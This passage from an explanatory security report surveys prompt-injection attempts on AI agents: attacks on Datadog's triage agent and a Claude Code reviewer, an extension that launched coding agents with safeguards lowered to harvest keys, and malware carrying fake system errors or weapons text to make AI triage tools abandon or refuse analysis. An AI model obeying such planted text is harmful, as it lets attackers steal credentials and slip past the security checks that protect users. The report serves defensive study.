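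The agent refused both times and described the issues as attempts at manipulation. Datadog says a successful attack would have achieved little, because the workflow had no access to sensitive secrets and couldn't add code. Even the request to join the list would have failed, because the attacker used an invalid account name.

About two hours earlier, the same attacker had got much further without deceiving a model. An automated workflow in another Datadog repository pasted file names into a command, so a file with the right name could run code. The attacker's first attempt failed, but a second worked eighteen minutes later. Within about two minutes, they had added a harmless change to a new branch. Datadog's rules kept them from changing the main version of the code.

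Datadog also uses a language model to review proposed code changes, and that model had raised an alert about half a minute after the first attempt arrived. It worked as intended on text that an attacker had written, although the alert didn't prevent the second attempt. The company fixed the flaw that afternoon.

The attacker also succeeded elsewhere by exploiting ordinary flaws. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the campaign ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials with write access. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, describes another attempted attack on a model. The attacker replaced the configuration file of a project that used Claude Code to review changes, and Claude Code refused the new instructions within 82 seconds. Pillar calls this the only control in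 the campaign that stopped an attack as it ran, which seems inconsistent with the two refusals at Datadog.

The campaign also combined credential theft with agent hijacking. According to Pillar, the attacker compromised the project behind Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner, stole its publishing credentials, and then released a malicious extension for a popular code editor. On the machines of people who installed it, the extension started every major coding agent with its safeguards turned down and told it to collect keys. The stolen credentials let the attacker instruct agents directly instead of slipping text past a reviewer.

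The Datadog case is good evidence that blunt orders can fail against a recent model, even when they claim to be part of a security test. But the attacker didn't try a false explanation with no orders in it, and the agent sorted bug reports, not security alerts.

### Malware that addresses its analysts

Other attempts target the models that defenders use to examine suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first widely reported sample, a program that appeared in June 2025 and contained text telling any AI model that read it to disregard its instructions. The program looked like a component or an experiment, and the attempt failed against some models. Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless* reports that Check Point's AI analyser classed the file as malicious and noted the attempted manipulation.

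A year later, the attempts had become more specific. *macOS.Gaslight*, from SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, analyses a Mac backdoor that the team attributes with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The backdoor carries 38 fake system messages that imitate the internal messages of an AI triage tool. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, they warn of expired tokens, memory and disk errors and repeated failures. They are meant to make the agent abandon the analysis, so they don't have to convince it that the file is harmless.

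UNC6780, also called TeamPCP, is the group that Mandiant found attacking security scanners with prompt injection. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that some of the group's malware also contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the group probably wanted a scanner's model to refuse the file before reaching the malicious code below. SecurityBrief adds that the group put such text in comments, which a computer skips when it runs a program.

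The trick exploits the training that makes models refuse dangerous requests, so a more cautious model could be more vulnerable. Its success also depends on what the scanner does after a refusal. If the scanner passes every file it hasn't flagged, the malware gets through. If it sends refused files to a person, the text makes the malware easier to catch, because few ordinary JavaScript files mention nuclear weapons.

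None of these reports gives a success rate against real customers, and databases of AI incidents can overstate the attempts' success. OECD's AI-generated entry, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), classes Gaslight as an incident in which a misled AI system contributed to harm. But SentinelLABS's account of what the malware's makers intended isn't evidence that any company's triage agent stopped its analysis.

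All the attempts on security models described here fit the first combination. The attackers wanted to lower their chance of getting caught during an attack they were already carrying out, and they had no use for the agent's response permissions. Adding the text to an existing program takes almost no effort, and if it fails, the attacker loses little more than a file that might have been detected anyway. On the assumptions above, this is one of the easiest and least risky ways to use a hijack, so it isn't surprising that criminals tried it early.

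According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, UNC6780 also makes money in an older way, by collecting credentials for AI tools and selling them to other criminals. The buyers can then use those tools without hiding instructions in content the tools read.

### What the missing cases can show

No public report appears to confirm that an intruder has hijacked an agent with response permissions at a real company and made it isolate a machine, disable an account or change a firewall. Tenet's demonstrations, which came closest, were laboratory tests.

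The absence of a public case is good evidence that the method isn't yet common. Security companies have a strong reason to publicise the first one, and several now sell products that they say would have prevented it. Investigators at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Google have also been looking, since all three have published accounts of smaller attempts. The absence is also consistent with the hackerbot-claw campaign, in which the attacker got further through ordinary flaws than by trying to manipulate models.

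The lack of published cases can't rule out a small number of hijacks. Nobody knows what share of such hijacks gets recognised and published, but suppose it is one in five. The chance of hearing about none would then be about 33% (0.8⁵) if there had been five, 11% if there had been ten, and about 1% if there had been twenty. At that rate, the lack of published cases would be strong evidence against dozens of hijacks but weak evidence against a handful.

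The publication rate could well be lower than that, because a SOC that mistakes a hijack for one of the agent's ordinary errors won't report it. Publication also takes time. CrowdStrike published its count of the customers affected in August 2025 the following February.

The absence of known cases is even weaker evidence of how well agents resist hijacking. Judging that would require knowing how many agents hold response permissions and how many intruders have tried to use them, and there seem to be no reliable figures for either. If only a few hundred companies have such agents and most intruders have never encountered one, there would be few cases even if every agent were easy to hijack. The record so far also comes mostly from a period when many agents could only read and recommend, so it's a poor guide to what will happen as companies give them more permissions.

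The number of attempts is probably growing. Last Week in AI, a news digest, reports that Google's researchers counted 32% more malicious prompt injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, none of them particularly sophisticated. The figure is second-hand and covers prompt injection in general, so it may be a poor guide to attempts on SOCs.
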